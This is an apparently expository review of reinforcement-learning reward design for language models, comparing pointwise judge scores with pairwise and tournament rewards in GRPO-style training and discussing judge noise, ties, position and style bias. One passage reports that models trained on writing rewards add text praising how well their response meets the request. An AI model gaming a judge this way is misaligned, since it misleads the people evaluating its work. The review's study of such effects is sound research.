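*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument for research reports. A judge has to score a long text against many criteria with a single number, so the same score may mean different things on different prompts. As the policy learns to satisfy the easiest criteria, most responses score about the same. The paper concludes that rewards should come from comparisons within the group, which fits the way GRPO already calculates advantages.

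This conclusion combines two choices that a developer can make separately, the baseline and the reward. For example, a judge could compare each response with a fixed anchor while a critic predicts the response's chance of winning. What a reward model learns from preferences matters for the choice of baseline, and the reliability of judges and the bunching of scores matter for the choice of reward.

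### Constants that preferences leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ changes nothing:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_i)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_j)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

One reward model might score every poem 50 points higher than another model does and every recipe 20 points lower, and both would fit the same preferences equally well. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant:

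$$[R_i+c(x)]-[\bar R+c(x)]=R_i-\bar R$$

The standard deviation stays the same too, so GRPO computes identical advantages from either model's scores.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) argues against PPO because it can learn different policies from two reward models that express the same preferences. Such models can differ by a constant for each prompt, which PPO's critic has to learn. The paper's alternative samples two responses per prompt and learns from the difference between their scores, which is essentially a group baseline with two responses.

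But an accurate critic removes the constant as well. The constant raises the expected reward of every partial response by the same amount, so

$$[R+c(x)]-[V(s_t)+c(x)]=R-V(s_t)$$

The constant also cancels when the algorithm bootstraps, because each temporal-difference residual adds it once and subtracts it once. The remaining difference is practical, since a group average removes the constant immediately, however large it is, while a critic has to learn it, and the critic's errors add noise until it does. The Bradley–Terry formula is therefore a reason to use a prompt-specific baseline, which either a group or a critic can provide.

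The argument for comparing answers to the same prompt is stronger when the alternative is a single baseline for the whole batch, which ignores differences between prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in scores. The mean squared advantage would therefore be nearly four times as large with a batch average as with an exact baseline for each prompt. If prompts accounted for a similar share of the variance in Hu and colleagues' reward scores, their good result with a batch average on chat prompts is surprising.

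Preferences between responses to the same prompt do not determine the constant a reward model adds to all of that prompt's scores, but the constant can still be informative. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30 per cent of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The chosen responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average rating of the chosen responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction did not change the order of responses within each prompt, so it must have discarded real information about which prompts had better responses. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, a type of training that leaves the constants undetermined.

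That information helps filter data but does not help update the policy, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives and subtracting a valid baseline does not change the expected update.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that preference-trained reward models are reliable about which response is better but not about how much better it is. This doesn't follow from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a larger score difference means a higher probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Whether a particular reward model's score differences match the real probabilities has to be tested empirically.

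### Do judges compare better than they score?

Some differences are easy to see side by side but hard to place on a scale. *MENLO* (2025) tested judges on whether a response reads as if a native speaker had written it, in 47 languages. The judges graded responses on a five-point rubric, one at a time or in pairs. Grading in pairs improved their accuracy at identifying the preferred response by up to 18.0 per cent. Giving judges three graded examples when they graded one response at a time produced little of this improvement. Judges grading in pairs still graded each response and could give both the same grade, so the improvement did not depend on forcing them to pick a winner.

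Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about asking a judge to choose the better response. Landesberg had GPT-5 assess 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by choosing between them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily style could mislead four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took the response a judge had ranked lower, had another model rewrite it in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts, and counted how often the judge switched to it. They also presented pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well.

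| Measure | Pairwise choice | Pointwise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Landesberg: agreement with reference labels, counting a tie as half | 81% | 61% |
| Landesberg: ties in the same pairs | 4% | 60% |
| Tripathi and colleagues: switches to the restyled response | 35% | 9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues: ties between equally good responses | 2–7% | 85–93% |

Much of the disagreement comes from ties. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores, so many unequal responses tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but one response was better according to the reference labels, and the pairwise judge chose correctly in 78.5 per cent of the cases it decided. When the pointwise scores differed, they agreed with the labels 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 81 per cent for pairwise choices. Most of the gain therefore comes from breaking ties. But when two responses are equally good, a judge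 that almost never declares a tie has to choose on some other basis, which could well be style.

A developer can also reduce ties without comparing samples. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski average ten sampled ratings from each of their two closed judges, which gives a finer scale than a single rating.

Coarse scores do not fully explain the results of Tripathi and colleagues. In another test, one response followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Pairwise and pointwise judges both usually identified the better response. When the worse response was also more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The pointwise judges could therefore detect a real fault regardless of style. But whether a response follows a formatting instruction is easy to check without a comparison,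 unlike the quality of many stories or pieces of advice.

A response's length can also mislead a judge. The elaborate rewrites, which were wordier and used more complex vocabulary, changed 35.2 per cent of pairwise verdicts and 9.3 per cent of pointwise ones. Assertive and flattering rewrites had nearly the same effect.

Landesberg's results also show why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value for training. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt. A prompt-specific baseline removes the differences between prompts, so training depends on the within-prompt correlation. When the judge had to pick the best of four responses, its improvement over random choice was only 21 per cent of what perfect selection would have achieved.

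Using a better judge can help as much as changing the judging format. On a sample of 500 prompts, the within-prompt correlation ranged from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 19 to 69 per cent. When the judge chose between two responses, pairwise judging raised that share from 21 to 61 per cent. But when Landesberg compared every pair in groups of four and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

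### How stable are pairwise verdicts?

A judge may also contradict itself when the responses haven't changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models as judges. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts disagreed with the same judge's majority verdict. Most comparisons were stable, with a median disagreement rate of 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but the rate exceeded 20 per cent in more than a quarter of them. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

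Yagubyan chose close pairs on purpose. When the judges scored each response separately, the two in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Such close pairs make the test harder than an ordinary evaluation, but the responses in a training group come from one policy and may be just as close. The test used only 29 tasks and two small judges, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

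Judges can also favour whichever response comes first. Yagubyan reports that one judge preferred response A in 72 per cent of tasks and attributes this to A's position. However, the order varied at random between repetitions, so the judge may have preferred the content of response A. Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models partly because of strong position bias. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ranks agents' responses in a tournament, has the judge score each pair in both orders and adds the results. This balances the positions but doubles the number of judgments.

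Even stable verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. Tripathi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8 per cent of samples. The 70-billion-parameter version did so in 7.6 per cent. When these judges ranked three responses together, replacing one response reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17 per cent of cases. A response's rank can therefore depend on which other responses are in its group.

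*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified human annotators also struggled to keep their preferences consistent on complex, high-quality responses, so agreement with human preferences is an imperfect measure of a judge's reliability.

### Why scores bunch together

Zhang and colleagues call the bunching of pointwise scores "discriminative collapse". As their agents got better at tasks such as planning trips and writing research reports, the judge's scores within a group clustered in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When they had the judge repeatedly score the same responses from one group, one response's score varied about as much between repetitions as scores varied between different responses.

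If the judge's noise is independent of quality, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})$$

When noise alone could produce all the variation in a group's scores, the scores contain almost no information about which response is better. A single group shows that this can happen but not how often.

Checkers that mark answers right or wrong have a similar problem. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40 to 69 per cent as Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 40 per cent of prompts produced both right and wrong answers late in training. In both cases, the policy had improved until many groups contained only correct answers.

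Responses can get similar scores because they are equally good or because the scale is too coarse to separate them. Comparing them directly helps only when the scale is too coarse. The tied pairs in Landesberg's study show that a judge can sometimes distinguish responses that it scored the same. However, in many of those pairs the two responses came from different models or system prompts, so they probably differed more than responses in a training group do.

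Landesberg also ran a pilot that was closer to the situation in training, with four responses from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The judge picked the best response 27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. The pilot is too small to show whether a pairwise judge would do better.

Scores can also bunch together because the criteria are saturated. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a policy may satisfy a rubric's stylistic items long before it improves its use of evidence or depth of analysis. More demanding criteria could then spread the scores out again without a switch to pairwise judging.

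### Near-ties become full-strength signals

Dividing by the standard deviation makes bunching worse, as two groups of four responses show.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.1, 7.1, 7.2 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| 2, 5, 5, 8 | 2.12 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −3, 0, 0, +3 |

GRPO treats a gap of 0.2 points, which may be pure chance, the same as a gap of six points. Under Dr. GRPO, the group with the 0.2-point gap gets advantages 30 times smaller than the other group's. Gao and colleagues observe that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

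Random noise of this kind does not push the policy in any consistent direction, because over many groups it favours each response about equally often. It does make the updates less accurate, increasingly so as near-ties take up more of the batch. A small but consistent error is more harmful, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in models that generate images. One reward model encouraged oversaturated colours and another encouraged unnaturally dark pictures, and the scores kept rising while image quality declined. Their paper, *Pref-GRPO*, calls the inflated differences an "illusory advantage" and notes that shrinking the advantages slows the drift but does not change its direction.

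The proposed remedy replaces the scores with win rates from comparisons within the group, which also changes what the policy learns to maximise. Win rates, too, can exaggerate the differences between nearly tied responses. If a judge ranks four responses consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.37, however close the responses are in quality. If the four are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, the typical standard deviation is 0.29. With eight responses, the figures are 0.33 and 0.19. The random figure falls further because each response is in more comparisons, so chance averages out better. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in spread between a clear ranking and a random one.

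Ranks have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues give the best response in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between them. In the group with scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, the two tied responses would get −0.67 and +0.67, because each response must have its own rank. Ranks and win rates prevent one extreme score from dominating, but they discard the evidence that a group has no clear winner. Whether they improve training depends on how often the judge orders the responses correctly.

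One wrong score can also distort the advantages of the other responses in the group. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, but the judge is fooled into giving the worst one a 10. The average rises from 6.5 to 7.75, so the advantage of the response that deserves a 7 falls from +0.5 to −0.75. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to limit this effect by assessing each response in two ways and reducing the influence of scores that the paired assessments do not support.

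An error in one response's score mostly adds noise to the updates for the other responses. With a leave-one-out baseline, the error is independent of those responses, so it does not bias their updates. The lasting harm comes from the positive advantage that the worst response receives, and a critic would not prevent that either.

### When the judge prefers one style

Subtracting the group average does not remove a reward model's consistent preference for one type of response, such as long answers. Niu and colleagues counter the preference for length by ranking shorter correct answers above longer ones. Their method needs a checker to establish which answers are correct, so it does not transfer directly to unverifiable tasks.

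Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, study the problem in agents that talk to users. Faced with the same request, an agent might answer directly, ask for missing information, report its progress while it works, or confirm before it acts. Several of these strategies may be reasonable, but a reward model may favour one regardless of how well the agent carries it out. Tong and colleagues call a reward model $\delta$-fair if two equally good responses with different strategies always satisfy

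$$|R(x,y_i)-R(x,y_j)|\le\delta$$

In the example below, the reward model adds three points to every direct answer.

| Response | True quality | Score | Advantage in a mixed group | Advantage within its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, weaker | 5 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| Direct answer, stronger | 7 | 10 | +2 | +1 |
| Clarifying question, weaker | 6 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Clarifying question, stronger | 8 | 8 | 0 | +1 |

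In the mixed group, the best response gets no credit, and the largest advantage goes to a direct answer. Comparing responses only within a strategy removes the three-point bonus. ARC (advantage regularization via conditioning) does this by giving each training prompt an instruction that names one strategy. All responses in a group then follow the same instruction, so the group average becomes a baseline for that strategy. After training, the model receives no such instruction and chooses its own strategy.

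The method also removes real differences between strategies. In the example, clarifying questions score one point higher on average, but the advantages within each strategy don't reflect this. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward which strategy suits a request. It has to learn that from another source, such as the strategy labels in the training data. Two language models chose a plausible strategy for each example, and human annotators settled the unclear cases.

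A critic would limit the effect of the bonus for direct answers in a different way. Once the first words of a response show that it is a direct answer, an accurate critic includes the bonus in its predicted score, so the bonus no longer affects the advantages of later words. But the words that determine the strategy still get credit for the bonus, so the policy still learns to answer directly too often.

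Tong and colleagues support their method with an idealised calculation. They treat each score as the average for its strategy plus random variation, with variances $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$ between strategies and $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$ within them. For groups of $K$ responses, the variance of the advantage is

$$(\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}+\sigma^2_{\text{intra}})\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\ \text{in mixed groups},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{intra}}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\ \text{within one strategy}$$

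The calculation treats every difference between strategies as unwanted, including differences in quality, so it shows that ARC reduces variance but not that the variance it removes was bias.

Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use tools in simulated customer service. The table gives the average score on five sets of airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Algorithm | Without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
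| GRPO | 33.4% | 41.7% |
| PPO | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| DAPO | 34.1% | 34.2% |

The gain under GRPO is large, but the overall results do not fit the explanation well. DAPO also compares responses within a group, yet it hardly improved, while PPO, which normally takes its baseline from a critic, gained almost five points. On the 2026 AIME, though, PPO with ARC fell from 30.8 to 19.2 per cent. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits vary between algorithms and tasks.

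Two other features of the method could explain part of the gain. The strategy instructions may have exposed the model to more varied behaviour, and the full method adds a term that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. Removing the instructions from a random fifth of the training prompts lowered the average on the older airline and retail tasks from 47.0 to 35.0 per cent. The instructions mattered, but this test does not show how much of their benefit came from fairer comparison and how much from greater variety.

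*One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) found a different pattern in mathematics. The experiments grouped responses by strategy and adjusted the baseline either to shift credit towards each response's own subgroup or to accentuate the differences between subgroups. Both adjustments modestly improved results on four competition benchmarks with two base models, but accentuating the differences helped more. A plausible reason is that a mathematics checker rewards correct answers regardless of strategy. If one strategy earns higher rewards, it solves the problem more often, and the policy should learn to use it. With a judge, a higher average for one strategy could reflect either better responses or the judge's preference for that strategy, and the scores alone do not show which.

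## Do rewards built from comparisons beat pointwise scores in experiments?

In most published experiments, rewards built from ranks or comparisons did better than pointwise scores, but many of these experiments also changed the judge, what it could read, or the size of the updates. The smallest change is to rank responses by a reward model's pointwise scores and use only the ranks. Larger changes include having a judge read several responses together or running a tournament within the group.

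### Keeping only the order of the scores

In *GOPO*, Choi and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change only the step that turns its scores into advantages. If response $i$ has rank $\rho_i$ in a group of $K$, where rank 1 is the highest score, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{K-1}$$

The rest of the algorithm is GRPO. The difference is clearest in a group of five where the three middle scores are similar.

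| Score | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −1.60 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +1.56 |
| GOPO advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

GRPO treats the three middle responses as almost equal. GOPO pushes the policy away from the one that scored 5.0 and towards the one that scored 5.2. This helps only if the difference in score reflects a real difference in quality.

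Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise online posts and to answer chat prompts. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses to each. GPT-5 compared the GOPO model's responses with the GRPO model's on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won on most criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate at the end of training, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

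| Model size | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 56% | 52% |
| 4 billion parameters | 51% | 54% |
| 8 billion parameters | 56% | 57% |

These leads are modest, since 50 per cent would be a tie. The gain in speed was larger, with GOPO reaching GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. At that point, the two models' responses were about equally good according to GPT-5.

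Some of that speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, because it divides by the standard deviation. For GOPO the mean square is

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)}$$

which is about 1.7 for groups of eight. The typical advantage is therefore 31 per cent larger. An optimiser such as Adam cancels much of a constant factor like this, but Choi and colleagues do find that GOPO moves the policy away from its starting point faster, and they link this to the larger gradients. For the two bigger models, they also ended training when the GOPO policy had drifted a set distance, at which point the GRPO policy had drifted less. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would show how much of the lead comes from ranking.

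With GOPO, the smallest model reached higher peak scores on IFEval, and reached them earlier in training. This result did not depend on a judge, because a program can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions.

### A reward model that ranks responses together

Niu and colleagues use ranks similarly in their method, reinforcement learning with relative rewards (RLRR). On tasks without a checker, the best response gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between. Subtracting the group average from these rewards gives GOPO's advantages on a different scale.

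They also trained a ranking reward model, which reads four responses together and outputs their order. With eight responses per prompt, it ranks two sets of four. The table gives the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, after training with the ranking model or with one of two existing pointwise reward models. An open model built for the benchmark graded the writing.

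| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Ranking reward model | – | 81.3 |

The policy scored 70.9 before reinforcement learning. Replacing scores with ranks added 0.8 and 1.6 points. Using the ranking reward model raised the better of those two results by another 6.6 points.

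The larger gain may have come from better rankings, produced by reading responses side by side, or from more suitable training data. Niu and colleagues trained the ranking model on ranked responses that models of different sizes had written to 10,000 prompts, whereas the two pointwise models came from other developers. The experiment did not include a pointwise model trained on the same data, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

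In a test on mathematics, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones, then ordered the answers within each category either with a ranking model or, as a control, at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3 per cent with GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the ranking model. A random order contains no information about quality, so about 70 per cent of the ranking model's gain over GRPO must have come from something else, such as the spacing of the rewards or chance differences between runs.

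The benefit in mathematics also depended on group size. RLRR led GRPO by one point with groups of eight, but both averaged 55.4 per cent with groups of 16. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, so a ranking adds less.

Ranking responses together can take less compute than scoring them separately. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps in mathematics take 79 GPU-hours with the ranking model and 86 with a pointwise reward model, because one pass through the ranking model covers four responses.

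### A random groupmate as the reference

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces scores with comparisons. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one response in each group at random as the reference, and a judge compares the other responses with it. A response gets a reward of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. For a group of 16, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

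BRPO builds this reward from comparisons within the group and uses it directly as the advantage. It does not subtract a group-average baseline, because a random response should beat another random response about half the time, which makes the expected reward roughly zero.

The average is close to zero only over many choices of reference. If the reference is poor, almost every response gets +1. BRPO therefore discards a prompt if at least 13 of the 16 rewards have the same sign, which could discard a lot of data. The published formula gives the reference itself −1, so if the judge ranked all 16 responses consistently, the algorithm would drop the prompt for seven of the 16 possible references, the top four and the bottom three.

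Jia and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier training step as the reference. They rejected the idea because the policy soon produces better responses, and comparisons with a much weaker response provide little training signal.

The main tests of BRPO were on Chinese creative writing. Its judge, trained from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes criteria for the prompt, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. The baseline was GRPO with a conventional reward model, which scores one response at a time. In the table, the fine-tuned model had already been trained on example responses.

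| Starting model | Training | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| | GRPO, pointwise scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| | BRPO, comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| | GRPO, pointwise scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| | BRPO, comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

A different method scores higher on each of the two benchmarks. Jia and colleagues trust their in-house test more, because the base model trained with GRPO received the highest WritingBench score even though it had begun to write largely unreadable text. The writing results for RLRR therefore also warrant caution, since they come from WritingBench alone. A weakness of the in-house test is that its grader is another reward model, trained on preferences between responses to the test prompts.

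Human ratings give some support to BRPO. People compared responses to 166 prompts from the BRPO and GRPO versions of the fine-tuned model. They preferred the BRPO version 28 times and the GRPO version 18 times, and rated the two as equal 120 times. This difference could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the model before reinforcement learning was much clearer, with 47 wins and 13 losses.

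Models trained on writing rewards may add a passage explaining how well the response meets the request. Comparisons did seem to reduce this problem. On average, these passages were seven times as long in the base model trained on pointwise scores as in the BRPO model.

The comparison judge was less accurate than the pointwise reward model, which had trained on far more data. On two sets of human preferences about writing, the judge picked the preferred response 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the reward model. Accuracy on a fixed test set evidently did not determine how useful each was in training. The comparison judge also writes a critique before scoring, whereas the reward model produces only a number, so the experiment does not show whether the critique, the comparison or BRPO itself made the difference.

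*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides each group into random pairs instead. A judge compares each pair in both orders, and the algorithm ignores the pair if the two verdicts conflict. A group of eight needs eight judgments, the same number as pointwise scoring. Winners get a smaller reward if they are longer than the shortest winner in the group, and responses that differ in meaning from the others get a bonus.

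Cao and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters, and they report better quality and more varied responses than with PPO or GRPO. The length adjustment and diversity bonus could explain part of this improvement.

### Tournament formats and their costs

A single comparison shows only whether a response is better than one other. Comparing every pair gives a full ranking, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues tested five ways to rank a group:

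- **All pairs:** every response meets every other, and its share of wins determines its rank.
- **Anchor:** the policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable token, and the judge compares the other responses with it.
- **Seeded knockout:** comparisons with the anchor give a provisional ranking. The strongest response then meets the weakest, the second strongest meets the second weakest, and losers drop out.
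- **Double elimination:** a response drops out after two losses, and the first opponents are random.
- **Swiss system:** responses with similar records meet over a fixed number of rounds.

The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards, which the algorithm then normalises within the group as GRPO does.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning with each reward format. For 250 test requests, two judges compared the model's answers with a stronger model's reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 16.4 per cent of these comparisons.

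| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons. The saving grows with group size, and a group of 16 needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. The anchor format used the fewest comparisons and did worst, perhaps because it does not directly compare two responses that both beat the anchor. However, with 250 test requests, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about three percentage points, so the order of the formats is uncertain.

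Zhang and colleagues used the seeded knockout in their main experiments. The table compares it with GRPO trained on pointwise scores. The first two rows are win rates against reference answers, and the third is an average score on three writing benchmarks.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
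| Writing | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

These are the largest gains in any of the experiments, but the comparison on the agent tasks was unequal because GRPO's judge read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the model's reasoning and tool calls. ArenaRL's judge could therefore reward a sensible search or penalise a wasteful one. A pointwise judge with the same information might have closed some of the gap.

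On the research task, many runs exceeded the model's context limit and produced no answer. The share of runs with a valid answer was 32 per cent before reinforcement learning, 17 per cent after GRPO and 99 per cent after ArenaRL. The win rates count only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2 per cent comes from only 17 reports. ArenaRL clearly taught the model to finish the task, but side-by-side judging may not have been necessary for that.

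The writing result is easier to interpret because writing requires no tools, and there the gain over GRPO was 6.7 points.

ArenaRL also did better with larger groups. On travel planning, it reached 20.8 per cent with groups of two, 32.5 with groups of eight and 41.8 with groups of 16. Every version used eight groups per step, though, so the version with groups of 16 trained on eight times as many runs as the version with groups of two. The improvement could come from the extra data, finer rankings or both.

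### Tournaments only where the checker finds no difference

Comparisons can also supplement a checker. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics and programming, and keeps the ordinary right-or-wrong reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When the answers are all right or all wrong, a judge compares their reasoning.

The tournament starts before the group is complete. When a response finishes, the judge compares it with the best, median and worst of those already ranked. For a group of 16, this takes about 42 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The responses used for comparison come from the current group, so they do not become outdated as the policy improves.

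Raw win rates would be misleading in such a tournament, because some responses face stronger opponents than others. Zhou and colleagues instead use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each response's strength from the verdicts, so beating the best response counts for more than beating the worst. A penalty on large strengths prevents one lucky win from producing an extreme value. The algorithm then rescales the strengths so that the best response in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

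With an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the method beat training on checked answers alone by an average of 7.6 per cent on competition mathematics and programming. It also shortened training by 27 to 41 per cent and saved nearly half the computation for generating responses, because the algorithm no longer discarded groups with equal rewards.

One advantage of this evidence is that mathematics and programming benchmarks do not need a judge to grade the final answers. The model became more accurate, so the comparisons must have contained useful information about reasoning. But part of the gain over the checker alone may come just from having some signal in groups that would otherwise have none. The result also concerns tasks where correctness is well defined, and a gap in a proof may be easier for a judge to detect than a weakness in a story.

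Normalisation adds a risk in groups where every answer is wrong. The most convincing wrong answer still gets a reward of 1, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the update as strong as in a group with correct answers. This helps if that answer's reasoning is closer to a solution, but does harm if the judge merely finds the answer more persuasive.

### Tournaments for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO*, by Yang and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test of comparisons against pointwise scores. It tests five pointwise methods, all-pairs comparison and ten tournament designs, using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports. Every method used the same prompts, eight responses per prompt and the same judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt in advance, and the judge used it both to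 score responses and to compare them.

In the basic tournament, the judge compares the responses in random pairs. The winner of each pair gets one point and advances, until one response remains. With eight responses, four end with no points, two with one point, one with two and the winner with three. The algorithm rescales the points to between 0 and 1, adds a reward for following the required format, and calculates advantages as GRPO does.

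One such tournament ranks responses only crudely. If every response has the right format, the winner's advantage is about +2.0 and each first-round loser's is −0.8. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it gets the same −0.8 as the worst. Repeating the tournament with new random pairs and adding up the points should correct errors caused by unlucky pairings. A second design puts responses in sets of four, from which two advance.

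The table gives overall scores on the Deep Research Bench benchmark after one and two passes through the training data. A single-score judge gives each report one number, and an item-by-item judge scores each rubric item. GDPO is a pointwise method that normalises each item's scores separately before combining them.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, single score | 35.95 | 37.38 |
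| Dr. GRPO, item by item | 36.97 | 37.51 |
| GRPO, single score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, item by item | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, item by item | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Knockout in pairs, 1 tournament | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Knockout in pairs, 2 tournaments | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Knockout in pairs, 3 tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Knockout in pairs, 4 tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 |
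| Knockout in pairs, 8 tournaments | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Sets of four, 1 tournament | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Sets of four, 2 tournaments | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Sets of four, 3 tournaments | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Sets of four, 4 tournaments | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Sets of four, 8 tournaments | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The model scored 32.13 before training. After one epoch, all-pairs comparison scored 3.5 points higher than the best pointwise method. After two epochs, GDPO matched all-pairs comparison, and the best tournament scored more than four points higher than both.

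GDPO improved late in training without comparing responses during judging, while the other pointwise methods gained little or got worse in the second epoch. A plausible reason is that GDPO normalises each rubric item separately, which keeps an item useful even when its scores lie close together. If so, a developer could reduce some of the bunching of scores by combining the rubric items differently, without side-by-side judging.

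The tournament scores rise and fall with no clear pattern, although more repetitions should give a more accurate ranking and therefore better training. Three knockouts in pairs gave the best model after one epoch but the worst of its design after two. Eight tournaments in sets of four had the lowest tournament score after one epoch and the highest after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but each result comes from a single training run, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

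The best tournament's score is also inflated by chance, because it is the highest of ten. The ten designs averaged 47.1 after one epoch, about one point more than all-pairs comparison. After two epochs they averaged 51.8, about one point more than both GDPO and all-pairs comparison. Their scores had a standard deviation of three to four points, so these leads are small.

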